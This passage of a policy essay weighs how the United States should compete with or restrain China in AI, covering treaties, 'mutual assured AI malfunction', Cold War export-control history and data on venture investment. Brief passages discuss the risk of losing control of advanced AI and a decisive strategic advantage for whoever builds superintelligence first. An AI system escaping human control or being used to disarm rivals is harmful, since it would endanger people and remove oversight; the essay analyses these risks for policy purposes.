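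Inspections could help because training the most advanced models still takes large data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor. But inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and as training becomes more efficient, smaller sites that are easier to hide will be enough. The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, in violation of American law, also suggests that controls can be evaded. Rendall and colleagues expect that ordinary hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence. Inspections would therefore delay development, perhaps for years, but not halt it permanently.

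An agreement also needs penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for these and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. A government that expected to dominate the world might tolerate even those. Governments are still far from an agreement with penalties, however. Abiri points out that the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, firmly committed its signatories only to meeting again.

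Other critics of racing would rely on threats. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each government would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by missile strikes. Wang's involvement was surprising because in January, as head of Scale AI, he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war".

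Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could slow a race for a while, but they are undecided whether countries should make them. As developers improve their defences against hackers and saboteurs, missiles may become the only threat left. A government could also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there. And countries preparing to sabotage each other's laboratories will find it harder to let inspectors in.

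The United States can share safety methods with China even if China shows no restraint. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to alignment in the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI.

### What the critics would fund

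In Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019), the policy researcher Justin Sherman made an early case for keeping ties between the American and Chinese AI sectors. Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, and researchers in the two countries wrote papers together. Sherman warned that broad export controls could cut American universities and companies off from money and knowledge, and preferred sanctions on the Chinese organisations that steal American technology. In a longer essay summarised by HSToday, Sherman added that the arms race framing treats AI as one thing, when the term covers many technologies. That objection applies well to Treasury's proposed flat ban. Much of the investment Sherman wanted to protect has since disappeared, so the argument now supports reopening ties more than preserving them.

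On this view, an American fund should be free to buy its one percent of Moonshot unless there is a specific reason against it, such as a military contract or stolen technology. Critics who fear a loss of control have a different reason to object, because Moonshot would probably spend part of the $500 million on training a more capable model, and American developers might then hurry to stay ahead. The same reasoning counts against investing $500 million in OpenAI or Anthropic, but hardly anyone in Washington proposes to forbid such investments.

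These critics could welcome the effect of an investment ban while disliking the reason for it. A ban may slow a Chinese developer, but slowing the rival is half of what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean by racing. If the ban delayed Moonshot by a month but persuaded Beijing to put far more state money into advanced models, it would increase the danger. Fear of AGI does not by itself determine whether to support a ban, since the same fear helped motivate Biden's chip controls.

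Werner suggests reassuring China without buying shares, by letting foreigners use the best American models on secure hardware so that they share the benefits but cannot copy the models. Werner does not want China to reach parity, but hopes this access would make falling behind less frightening. Rendall and colleagues would put money and effort into joint safety research, which carries its own risks as a form of funding.

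The two groups disagree much less about companies far from the frontier. The Hangzhou firm that sells customer-service software does not bring superintelligence closer, and neither does a maker of crop drones. Most critics of the race would not object to an American fund investing in either, but Treasury's proposed rule would forbid both investments.

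## Whether the Cold War is a good comparison

Officials who want to win an AI race invoke the Cold War, and so do some people who want to prevent one. "Mutual assured AI malfunction" adapts nuclear deterrence to AI, and the proposal to share alignment methods with China follows an American precedent with the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, since it helps to know when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would probably fail for AI.

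### The features compared

| Feature | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading powers | Two, far ahead in nuclear weapons | Two, far ahead in models, but dependent on Taiwanese chip factories |
| Military stakes | Weapons that could destroy either country | Software for armies, hacking and surveillance |
| Political systems | Democracy against a one-party state with almost no private business | Democracy against a one-party state with many private companies |
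| Trade in goods | $5 billion in 1989 | $415 billion in 2025 |
| Developers | Soviet ministries, and American contractors working to government orders | Mostly private companies with ordinary customers |
| What they compete over | Missiles and warheads, which inspectors and satellites can count | A technology with uses across the economy, which spreads by copying |

The comparison works fairly well for the number of leading powers, the military stakes and the opposed political systems, though the last two match only partly. China and the United States already deter each other with nuclear weapons, whatever happens in AI. And unlike the Soviet government, the Chinese government rarely tries to bring communist parties to power abroad.

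The Cold War comparison is weakest for trade. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Trade in Goods with USSR*, which covers 1985 to 1992, trade peaked in 1989, when Americans sold the Soviet Union $4.3 billion of goods and bought $0.7 billion. In 2025 they sold China $106.3 billion and bought $308.4 billion, according to Opportimes' *Increase in the US trade deficit* (2026). Inflation and economic growth explain only part of the difference, since trade with China was roughly 1.4 percent of American GDP in 2025, against 0.09 percent for the Soviet Union in 1989.

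The goods were different too. Food and raw materials made up almost three-quarters of American exports to communist countries in 1979 (Kornis, Fullerton and colleagues, 1980, *21st Quarterly Report to the Congress and the Trade Policy Committee*). Soviet imports from all countries equaled only 3.3 percent of Soviet GNP, and half came from Eastern Europe, according to the CIA's *Impact of Trade Embargo with USSR on U.S. Economy*. In the United States, a full embargo would have hurt farmers most, since they stood to lose over $2 billion of exports in fiscal 1982. A similar break with China would hurt far more people in both countries.

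But the two economies are moving apart. US–China trade fell by about 40 percent between 2022, when it reached a record $689 billion (GZERO Media, 2023), and 2025. Gopinath (2024), in *Changing Global Linkages*, found that after Russia invaded Ukraine, trade between rival blocs fell by about 12 percent relative to trade within them, and direct investment by about 20 percent. The split is smaller than in the Cold War, and countries outside both blocs play a larger part, according to Air Freight News' *US-China tensions fragmenting trade and investment, IMF finds*.

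Total trade also overstates how connected the two AI sectors are. Most US–China trade is in ordinary goods, and both governments now restrict trade in the chips, know-how and shares that matter to AI developers. In AI finance, the United States and China may soon be nearly as separate as the Cold War rivals were.

Private ownership is another large difference. An American could not have bought one percent of a Soviet missile bureau, because it had no shares. The Cold War therefore offers no close precedent for the Moonshot deal. The nearest cases are sales of factories, licences and equipment to the Soviet Union, which sometimes paid with Western loans.

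Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. They accept that an arms race in military AI could take place within the wider competition. How much that distinction matters depends on whether one country could turn a lead in AI into power over all the others.

### Whether the first to arrive keeps the lead

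*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out the steps behind the belief that leading in AI could give a decisive strategic advantage. AI systems first take over most of the research that improves AI. Progress then speeds up so much that rivals can't catch up. The leader uses its systems to develop new weapons, perhaps including missile defences and cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear forces. Finally, it can disarm everyone else without suffering much harm itself. The argument also assumes that the leader can control what it has built.

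A little arithmetic shows why a short lead might start to matter. Suppose a follower stays *L* months behind and the ability of AI systems, on some measure, doubles every *D* months. The leader's system is then

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as capable as the follower's. With a lead of three months and a doubling every year, the ratio is about 1.2. If automated research made ability double every month, the same three-month lead would give a ratio of 8. This assumes that the follower can't copy the leader and that a shortage of chips or slow experiments don't hold the leader back, and people who doubt the argument usually doubt one of these.

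The United States once had a monopoly of this kind. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. The United States had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was strong in Europe, and American leaders didn't want another war. In 1946 they proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

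People who believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage can answer that an early atomic bomb could destroy a city but could not disarm a country, while superintelligence could. The distinction is fair, but it also means that a lead in AI models is not enough. The leader would have to find hidden submarines, build interceptors or break into isolated military networks before its rival noticed and reacted.

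Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says in Wang's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025), an interview, that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, and often not those that monopolised the newest inventions. He thinks the concern over who invents something first is therefore mostly misplaced. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the historical cases come from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained many more ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine-made manufacturing further. Ding therefore pays most attention to schools and training that widen the supply of such people.

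Ding thinks America is ahead by this measure. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports the argument that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. China's lead in installing factory robots is some evidence against this, though a country can be good at automating factories but slow to bring software into hospitals or small firms.

The two views lead to different predictions. If a decisive advantage is coming, the leader's margin over its rivals should widen once AI does most of the research, and rivals should find it harder to reproduce each new model. The leader should also be able to turn better models into working weapons within months. If Ding is right, followers should stay close behind, and economic growth should depend on how many firms use AI well, regardless of where the best model was made.

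So far followers have stayed close, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did. This is only limited support for Ding's view, because people who believe in a decisive advantage expect the leader to pull away only after research is largely automated. Ding's cases also come from technologies that could not improve themselves. The historical record is a good guide to AI as long as people remain the bottleneck in research and production, but a much poorer one after that. Someone could reasonably plan for slow diffusion and still want to guard against a sudden lead.

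Someone who fears a decisive advantage should worry about Moonshot and hardly at all about the Hangzhou customer-service software company. Ding's account could reverse that order, because Americans can use Moonshot's open models too, while an investor who helps thousands of ordinary Chinese firms adopt AI might add more to Chinese power. Treasury's proposed flat ban covers small commercial developers, so it is easier to defend on Ding's view of power than on the view that one laboratory will win everything. But that defense would be an argument for slowing China's whole economy.

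### American firms and Soviet factories

American companies helped build Soviet heavy industry almost two decades before the Cold War. In May 1929 Ford agreed to supply plans and equipment for plants that would make 100,000 cars and trucks a year, according to American Heritage's *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine*. American firms provided about 70 percent of the hydroelectric equipment for a giant dam on the Dnieper River, and a Cleveland company was the main foreign contractor for the steelworks at Magnitogorsk. Some 380 American engineers and foremen helped run a tractor plant in Stalingrad. Ford was changing models, so it also sold $3 million of machinery that it would otherwise have scrapped.

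The Soviet Union learned to expand its motor industry without American help. Its capacity rose from a few thousand vehicles a year before 1928 to about 130,000 by the end of 1932, according to the CIA's *Role of Foreign Technology in the Development of the Motor Vehicle Industry* (1979). The American advisers had all gone home by the end of 1934, and output almost tripled over the next four years. During the Second World War, the plant that Ford had equipped made tanks and self-propelled guns, which the Soviet Union used against Germany as an ally of the United States. An American who correctly predicted in 1930 that the factory would be put to military use could still have been wrong about which country it would threaten.

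Historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union owed to this help. Anthony Sutton argued that its motor industry introduced no significant innovation of its own between 1917 and 1965. Robert Fraser, who wrote the CIA study, thought that Soviet engineers could keep up on their own and bought equipment abroad mainly for economic reasons. Imported equipment did not guarantee good results. Ironside notes in *Roundtable XXIII-28* (Lichtenstein, Ironside and colleagues, 2022) that the Ford-designed plant wasted materials and often did poor work, and that most American firms had no interest in dealing with the Soviets.

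The military value of the tractor plants is also disputed. Lotysz, in *The largest convertibles ever*, calls the belief that the plants could quickly switch to making tanks "somewhat exaggerated", because most tanks came from a separate industry. American policymakers later used that belief to justify their Cold War embargoes.

### The embargo and its gaps

Western governments coordinated those embargoes through CoCom, a committee based in Paris that operated from 1950 to 1994. Japan and most NATO members belonged to it. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and a single member could block an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the lists under its own laws. West European governments wanted more trade with communist countries than the United States did, and the members shortened the lists sharply in 1954.

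Soviet buyers and spies got some of the forbidden technology anyway. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold a Leningrad shipyard milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to hear, although some had become quieter before the machines arrived.

In 1968 the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded that the embargo had done little to weaken the Soviet military. Defenders of CoCom point to computers and microelectronics, where controls were strict and the Soviet Union fell far behind. But central planning also held back Soviet computing, and it is hard to tell how much of the gap each caused.

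### The Kama River truck plant

The best-documented case is the Kama River plant, the largest truck factory in the world, which began production in 1976. The Soviet Union bought nearly $1.3 billion of Western equipment and engineering help for it, about $500 million of that from American firms. The CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985) estimated that these purchases brought the plant into operation at least five years sooner. Sutton and Fraser could both accept that estimate, because it covers only the time the imports saved, not whether Soviet engineers could have managed without them.

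By the end of 1984 the plant had made about 562,000 trucks, based on the sum of the CIA's yearly figures. It had delivered between 45,000 and 65,000 of them, or roughly 8 to 12 percent, to the Soviet armed forces. *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations* (Farnsworth, 1980) reported that American intelligence had identified Kama trucks with the Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The American agreement had not restricted how the Soviets could use the trucks.

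This is stronger evidence than anything yet published about American venture capital and the Chinese army. It shows that foreign help made a civilian product available sooner and that soldiers used the product in a war. It can't show how much worse the Soviet army would have done without these trucks, since other Soviet plants also supplied the army.

Kama gained less from its imports than it could have. Workers left fire-protection equipment for the computer rooms outdoors until water damaged it, and most of a set of 86 riveting machines stopped working within two years because of abuse and theft. The CIA thought Kama had absorbed Western technology less well than other large Soviet projects had.

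The United States stopped all sales to the plant in 1981, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. This caused some delays, but the Soviets made what they needed themselves or bought it from Western Europe and Japan, including an entire engine assembly line from Fiat. Fraser considered the American government's consent in 1971 essential to the first phase of building, when the Soviets needed a great deal of advanced machinery quickly. A refusal then would probably have set them back more than the 1981 ban did.

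### The pipeline dispute of 1982

At about the same time, West European companies and banks agreed to supply pipe, compressors and credit for a gas pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres from Siberia. The Reagan administration objected that the pipeline would earn the Soviet government hard currency and make Western Europe dependent on Soviet gas. After Poland's rulers declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American licences.

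The European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told their companies to honour the contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the pipeline began carrying gas to Western Europe in 1984.

The Soviet Union got its pipeline and decades of income from the gas. Historians still argue about whether the sanctions hurt it more than they hurt the Western alliance, and about how dangerous dependence on the gas was. The fear of dependence looked exaggerated for most of the next forty years, but less so in 2022, when Russia cut most of its gas deliveries to Europe. Both sides had underestimated how long such a trade relationship could last and how differently a later government might use it.

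### Misjudging the rival

Decisions about what to sell a rival depend on estimates of its strength, and American estimates of Soviet strength were sometimes badly wrong. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Intelligence analysts soon forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

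American spy satellites then began to photograph Soviet launch sites. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of launchers ready for use to between 10 and 25, and the true number may have been as low as four. The United States had been ahead all along. The analysts had correctly judged that the Soviets could build such missiles, but wrongly assumed that they were building them as fast as possible. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

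American intelligence had earlier made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spies inside the American project had saved Soviet scientists time, and American analysts knew too little about how fast the Soviet work was going.

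Governments that see little of a rival's work can therefore overestimate or underestimate it. The 2017 claim that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI resembles the missile gap, while the surprise at DeepSeek's models is closer to the surprise at the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Open-weight models make some of these errors less likely because Americans can test them for themselves, as they can with Kimi K3, but they can't test a model that a Chinese developer keeps secret or easily count the chips used to train it.

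### Which lessons carry over

Judging from Kama, denial works best early, while the rival lacks something that few others can supply. That applies more to advanced AI chips than to money, because China is rich and has large investors of its own, whereas the Soviet Union was short of hard currency and modern machine tools. American capital for a famous developer such as Moonshot is more like the spare parts of 1981, which others could provide. An experienced investor's help for an unknown start-up may be closer to the machinery of 1971, though no investor can shorten a project by five years as visibly as a complete foundry can.

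The Soviet trouble with imported equipment is a poor guide to China. Moonshot's engineers have already trained a model near the frontier, so they would make better use of an American investor's help than the workers at Kama made of imported equipment. That makes the help more valuable, but the engineers also have less left to learn from it, and the Cold War record can't show which effect is larger.

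The lesson of the missing restriction on the Kama trucks applies only partly to investing in Moonshot. A fund could refuse to invest unless the company promised not to work for the army. But a shareholder with one percent would have little chance of enforcing that promise if the Chinese government wanted the company's help.

The United States also had no single trade policy during the Cold War. US–Soviet trade grew from $220 million in 1971 to $2.5 billion in 1976, according to JTA's *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade*, even though Congress had tied American credits to Jewish emigration and the two countries had thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against each other. The US government approved the Kama sales and later banned them, and it paid some former Soviet weapons scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. An American official who is sure that a new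 Cold War has begun would still have to decide which of these policies to copy.

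## What American money adds to Chinese AI, and what comes back

The CIA estimated that Western equipment saved the Soviet Kama truck plant at least five years. Nobody has made a similar estimate for American venture capital in Chinese AI. It would be harder to make, because a start-up that loses an American investor may get the same sum from a Chinese one. The American investor may also learn from the start-up, which the builders of Soviet factories rarely did from their customers.

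### How much Americans invested

CSET counted 167 American investors in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. They took part in 401 deals, 17 percent of those CSET found in the database Crunchbase. The deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which was 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised in those years. The $40.2 billion includes money from other investors in the same rounds, and CSET could not tell how much came from the Americans.

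Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, used a different database, PitchBook, and got a far lower figure. Deals with any foreign investor, American or not, made up 9 to 10 percent of Chinese AI venture funding at their peak between 2018 and 2021. Part of the difference may come from how firms like Sequoia Capital China are classified, since it shared a Californian firm's name but had Chinese partners. Counting such firms as American gives a much higher total for American money than counting them as Chinese. CSET also included some deals beyond the venture stages, and such deals are few but can be very large.

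American and other foreign investment in Chinese start-ups has fallen sharply. Jiang and Chen report in *US dollars exit China's VC market* that foreign capital in Chinese venture funding of all kinds fell by 60 percent in 2023, to $3.7 billion, a tenth of its 2021 peak. S&P Global (2024) counted only 21 American-backed rounds in the first quarter of 2024, worth $280 million. China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025) cites figures from the data firm Dealroom showing that Americans provided over 20 percent of Chinese start-up funding in 2017 and 2018 but under 2 percent in the first quarter of 2025.

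The US investment rules took effect only at the start of that last quarter, so they can't have caused most of the fall. KrASIA attributes the fall to Beijing's tighter control of technology companies from about 2020, which made foreign investors cautious, and then to pressure from Congress, which led some firms to spin off their Chinese arms.

Chinese investors pulled back as well. By Tng and George's count, venture funding for Chinese AI dropped from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023. Deals with a foreign investor were worth at most about $2.3 billion in 2021, so even if all of them had vanished, they would account for less than a sixth of the drop. The slump is therefore a poor measure of what Americans had been adding, though some of the lost "Chinese" money may have come from American pension funds through Chinese-run firms.

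Funding has since recovered. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to OODA Loop's *China's AI start-up funding triples to US$16b in first quarter*. Beijing's AI companies raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of the year, more than 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That implies a national total of around 300 billion yuan.

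Some foreign money came back too. Digital Today reports that deals in foreign currency more than doubled in the first quarter, to 210, and made up 67.3 billion of the 234.4 billion yuan invested in private Chinese companies in all sectors, or 29 percent. But the dollars in such deals can come from Singapore, the Gulf or a Chinese firm with a dollar fund. For AI alone, Tng and George's chart shows that deals with foreign investors made up 21.6 percent of the total value up to 12 April, but only 2.9 percent of the number of deals. That is about eight deals worth roughly $2 billion in total, so a single large round could account for most of the rise. Neither source separates Americans from other foreigners, and nearly all of these deals came before Beijing's reported rule requiring approval for American money.

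### How much would have come anyway

Additionality is the part of an investment's effect that would not have happened without that investor. Let *s* be the share of the $40.2 billion that Americans paid and *r*, as before, the share of their money that others would have replaced. The Americans then added

*s* × (1 − *r*) × $40.2 billion.

If Americans paid half and other investors would have replaced 70 percent of that, American money added a net $6.0 billion over seven years, or 5.5 percent of everything Chinese AI companies raised. Both the half and the 70 percent are guesses, so the table shows the results for other values.

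| Americans' share of the $40.2 billion | Others replace half | Others replace 70 percent | Others replace 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $5.0 billion (4.6%) | $3.0 billion (2.7%) | $1.0 billion (0.9%) |
| Half | $10.1 billion (9.1%) | $6.0 billion (5.5%) | $2.0 billion (1.8%) |
| Three quarters | $15.1 billion (13.7%) | $9.0 billion (8.2%) | $3.0 billion (2.7%) |

The results range from about 1 to 14 percent. PitchBook's narrower count would lower them. If a tenth of the funding came in rounds that included foreign investors, and those investors supplied half the money in those rounds, the result is 1.5 percent using the middle guess for *r*.

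The same calculation for early 2025, when Americans supplied 2 percent of the funding, gives a net addition of 0.6 percent. For early 2026, a generous assumption is that AI companies raised 29 percent of their money in foreign currency and that half of it was American, which would make the addition a little over 4 percent. The inputs would have to be much higher for American capital to be a large part of what now keeps Chinese AI going.

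An average addition of 5.5 percent, however, could mean that without American investors all 251 companies would have had slightly less money, or that most would have raised the same amount and a dozen would have failed. If one of those dozen became a leading developer, the average would badly understate the effect of American investment. The figure also leaves out delays, since a company that could have replaced all the American money might have needed nine months to find a new investor.

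*r* can also be negative. Other investors may follow a well-known American firm, as the Zhuhai fund apparently followed Intel into Easy Tech. If the American firm stayed away, the start-up would then lose more than that firm's money.

A cut in funding also does not produce an equal cut in ability. In *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, Lee points out that American companies got 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, yet the two countries' best models were only 2.7 percent apart on the Stanford survey's measure in March 2026. Lee attributes part of this to Chinese developers working to get more out of limited hardware, and wonders how long that can continue.

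### Where the replacement money comes from

The Chinese state is the largest alternative to foreign venture capital. Tng and George count more than 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, compared with fewer than ten per year before 2018. China also launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan that year.

In *Coming to the Rescue*, Chen, Gong and Li (2022) used the US–China trade war to test whether state funds step in when private investors leave. They collected data on 5,518 venture funds that invest in yuan and had backed Chinese manufacturers, and classed a fund as governmental if the state held at least a fifth of it. They measured how hard the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 hit each industry by combining the new tariff rates with the industry's earlier sales to the United States. If state funds behave differently from private ones, the difference should appear after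 2018 and mainly in the industries that the tariffs hurt.

After the tariffs, private funds pulled back from badly hit industries more than state funds did. Private funds had an average chance of 2.6 percent of investing in an industry, and the tariffs cut that chance by 2.3 or 2.4 points in the badly hit ones. For state funds the average was 3.7 percent and the cut only 0.7 points. The tariffs reduced both groups' chances of selling their shares through a stock-market listing by the same amount, so expectations of better exits do not explain why the state funds stayed.

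Chen and colleagues therefore have good evidence that state funds hold steady in bad times. But total investment in the hurt industries still fell, so state funds did not fill the gap. They also joined fewer first rounds there and concentrated on companies that already had investors. Among those, they favoured companies with more patent applications, and doubling a company's applications raised its chance of getting state money by about 3.6 percentage points.

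The tariffs were a different shock from an American investment ban, and the data exclude dollar funds. Still, the results suggest that *r* is high for a Chinese AI company with a track record and lower for one raising its first money. A state fund might readily replace the California fund's $20 million in Hangzhou, but only after another investor had taken the first risk.

Gulf investors are another possible source of money. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund of the oil company Saudi Aramco, joined a round of about $400 million for Zhipu, now Z.ai, according to the Financial Times. But Gulf companies also want American chips and partners, which gives the US government a way to discourage their investment in Chinese AI that it doesn't have with Tencent. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese holdings, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that April.

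Companies that are large enough can sell shares to the public. Z.ai, its competitor MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026 and together raised $2.4 billion. Z.ai listed a year after the US government put it on the Entity List. A listing also lets American investors put money in again, though without the advice that comes with a venture round. Going public helps young start-ups only indirectly. By 2025 the median Chinese AI company that reached a listing or sale had taken nearly ten years to do so.

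DeepSeek needed none of these sources at first. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it mainly through his hedge fund, and it became famous in January 2025 without American venture capital. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported its first outside funding only in June 2026, with Liang putting in a controlling share. According to Yicai Global, the investors in its Series B included Tencent, state-owned companies, and Chinese venture firms such as Gaorong Capital and Legend Capital.

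The internet companies have still more to spend. Lee cites an estimate that China's major technology companies will make $118 billion in capital investments in 2026, almost three times the value of all the funding rounds that Americans joined between 2015 and 2021. Alibaba alone raised about $10.2 billion by selling new shares. Developers inside these companies hardly need venture capital, so a ban on American venture investment barely affects them.

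### What state money changes

A Chinese state investor and an American pension fund may invest the same amount for different reasons. The pension fund wants a profit within about ten years. State-backed venture funds must meet conditions set by the guidance fund behind them. Chen and colleagues found that these conditions usually require a minimum share of the money to go to start-ups, and that local governments often add limits on location, industry and stage. Central funds attach fewer conditions.

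The Advanced Manufacturing Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund, shows how much policy can influence investment. Until the middle of 2018, 80 percent of its manufacturing investments were in chemicals and biological drugs. It then turned to electric motors and industrial machinery. American tariffs had just hit those industries, so a fund run only for profit would have had reason to avoid them.

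Suppose a district government replaces the California fund's $20 million on condition that the Hangzhou company opens a local office and moves its models to Chinese chips. If meeting those conditions costs $4 million, the company has $16 million left for its product. The American ban has then slowed the company a little, which the US government might count as a success, but it has also led the company to become a Huawei customer, which the government would hardly have wanted.

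Opinions differ on how badly state investors choose. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin argues in Science|Business that guidance funds allocate money on political grounds and that many of their projects produce little innovation. As evidence, Groenewegen-Lau notes that DeepSeek, Unitree and other celebrated Hangzhou companies did not grow out of such funds. Lee adds that the state can fund data centres but can't make anyone pay for AI services.

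Chen and colleagues are more favourable. In places where state funds had been more active before the trade war, start-ups in the affected industries applied for more patents afterwards, and most of the increase came from companies with private backers. They think the start-ups were competing to impress the state funds. The competition may have produced better technology, but companies can also file more patents simply because they know a funder counts them.

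If Groenewegen-Lau is right about waste, replacing American investors with state ones makes Chinese AI weaker for the same money. It also gives officials more influence over what companies build, and a municipal government investor is unlikely to object to a contract with the police or the army. American rules could therefore reduce *b* while making a larger share of it military. It is unknown which effect is larger, and the rules' supporters have mostly discussed the first.

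### The case of Kateeva

A knowledge spillover is know-how that passes from one firm or country to another without being sold. The best-known case in venture capital involves Chinese investment in an American company, Kateeva. Scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded it in 2008 to make machines that print OLED displays, the screens used in expensive phones and televisions. The company moved to Silicon Valley and raised three rounds of funding from respected American venture firms.

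By 2013 those investors were growing impatient. Kateeva's machines needed a lot of capital, and software companies offered quicker returns. In 2016 the company raised $88 million, mainly from Chinese investors, including the screen makers BOE and TCL, which were also its customers. Kateeva gave up a planned American listing in 2018, ran short of cash in 2019 and borrowed $15 million from a Chinese lender. The loan gave Chinese investors control of the board. Many of the original managers left, and manufacturing work and know-how appeared to move towards China.

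Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, use Kateeva's case to illustrate a double bind. The company might have failed in 2016 without Chinese money, but much of its technology seems to have left the United States after it took that money. The investors made screens themselves, so they could use what they learned right away, an advantage few American funds have in China.

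### What investors' countries learn

In *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (2020), Akcigit, Ates and colleagues asked whether Kateeva was typical. They identified 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015, and used American patents to follow what happened in the investors' home countries.

A promising new field attracts both investors and inventors, so a country's patents in the field would rise after its companies invested there, even if they had learned nothing. To account for this, Akcigit and colleagues paired fields. If a Japanese company made Japan's first investment in an American start-up working on a certain kind of sensor, they would compare Japan's later patents in that field with its patents in another field where it had a similar record over the previous five years but never invested.

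After the first investment, the investing country's patents in the chosen field rose by 17.1 percent relative to the paired field, and its citations of patents there rose by 31.3 percent. Other ways of sorting the patents gave increases of 12 to 20 percent for patents and 25 to 38 percent for citations. The investing companies also cited the start-ups' own patents more often. The effects were two to three times as large for Chinese investors, though the sample contained few of them and their investments were recent.

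Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows*, also found that knowledge flowed more strongly in fields close to basic science and in fields where the US government had ordered some patents kept secret. They call all these results correlations. The pairing removes differences that existed before the investment, but a company may invest just when it has decided to do more research in a field.

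They also built a model of two competing countries to work out what a government should do. In the model, a company from the lagging country can fund start-ups in the leading country that can't raise money at home. This raises growth in the leading country, but it also helps the lagging country catch up and may endanger the leading country's security. The leading country's government can make such investments cheaper or more expensive.

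The answer depends on the size of the security cost, which can't be estimated from the patents. As a stand-in, Akcigit and colleagues used what the United States spent on developing and deploying nuclear weapons, about 1.6 percent of GDP, or roughly $480 billion a year in today's economy. At that cost, the government does best to cut the barriers to foreign investors by 52 percent. At 2.3 percent, or roughly $690 billion, which includes more of the spending on nuclear weapons, it does best to raise them. Akcigit and colleagues regard the higher figure as a demanding standard and so lean towards openness, but someone who expects AI to matter more than nuclear weapons would find it easy to meet.

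Neither result can settle what Americans should do about Moonshot, because the model covers only investment from a lagging country in a leading country's start-ups. It assumes that start-ups in the lagging country can fund themselves, so companies from the leading country never invest in them. The model is a better guide to whether Washington should admit Chinese investors, or whether Beijing should admit American ones in a field that China leads.

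### What happened when America kept Chinese investors out

A 2018 US law, FIRRMA, let the government review small foreign stakes in American start-ups if the investor got a board seat or private technical information. Investors in critical technologies from 27 listed industries had to report certain deals in advance. Fiona Paine compared those industries with others before and after the law, in work that Paine and colleagues summarise.

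Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer start-ups in the listed industries than in the others. The total number of start-ups that got venture money in the listed industries also fell, by 10 percent. Chinese investors had taken part in only about a tenth of the rounds, so a 39 percent cut should have reduced the number of deals by roughly 4 percent even if nobody replaced them, which is two-fifths of the actual drop.

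American partners account for some of the difference. Venture firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones reduced their American investments by 29 percent relative to their investments abroad. Start-ups that lost a Chinese backer also found it harder to raise the next round, perhaps because new investors wondered why the old one had left.

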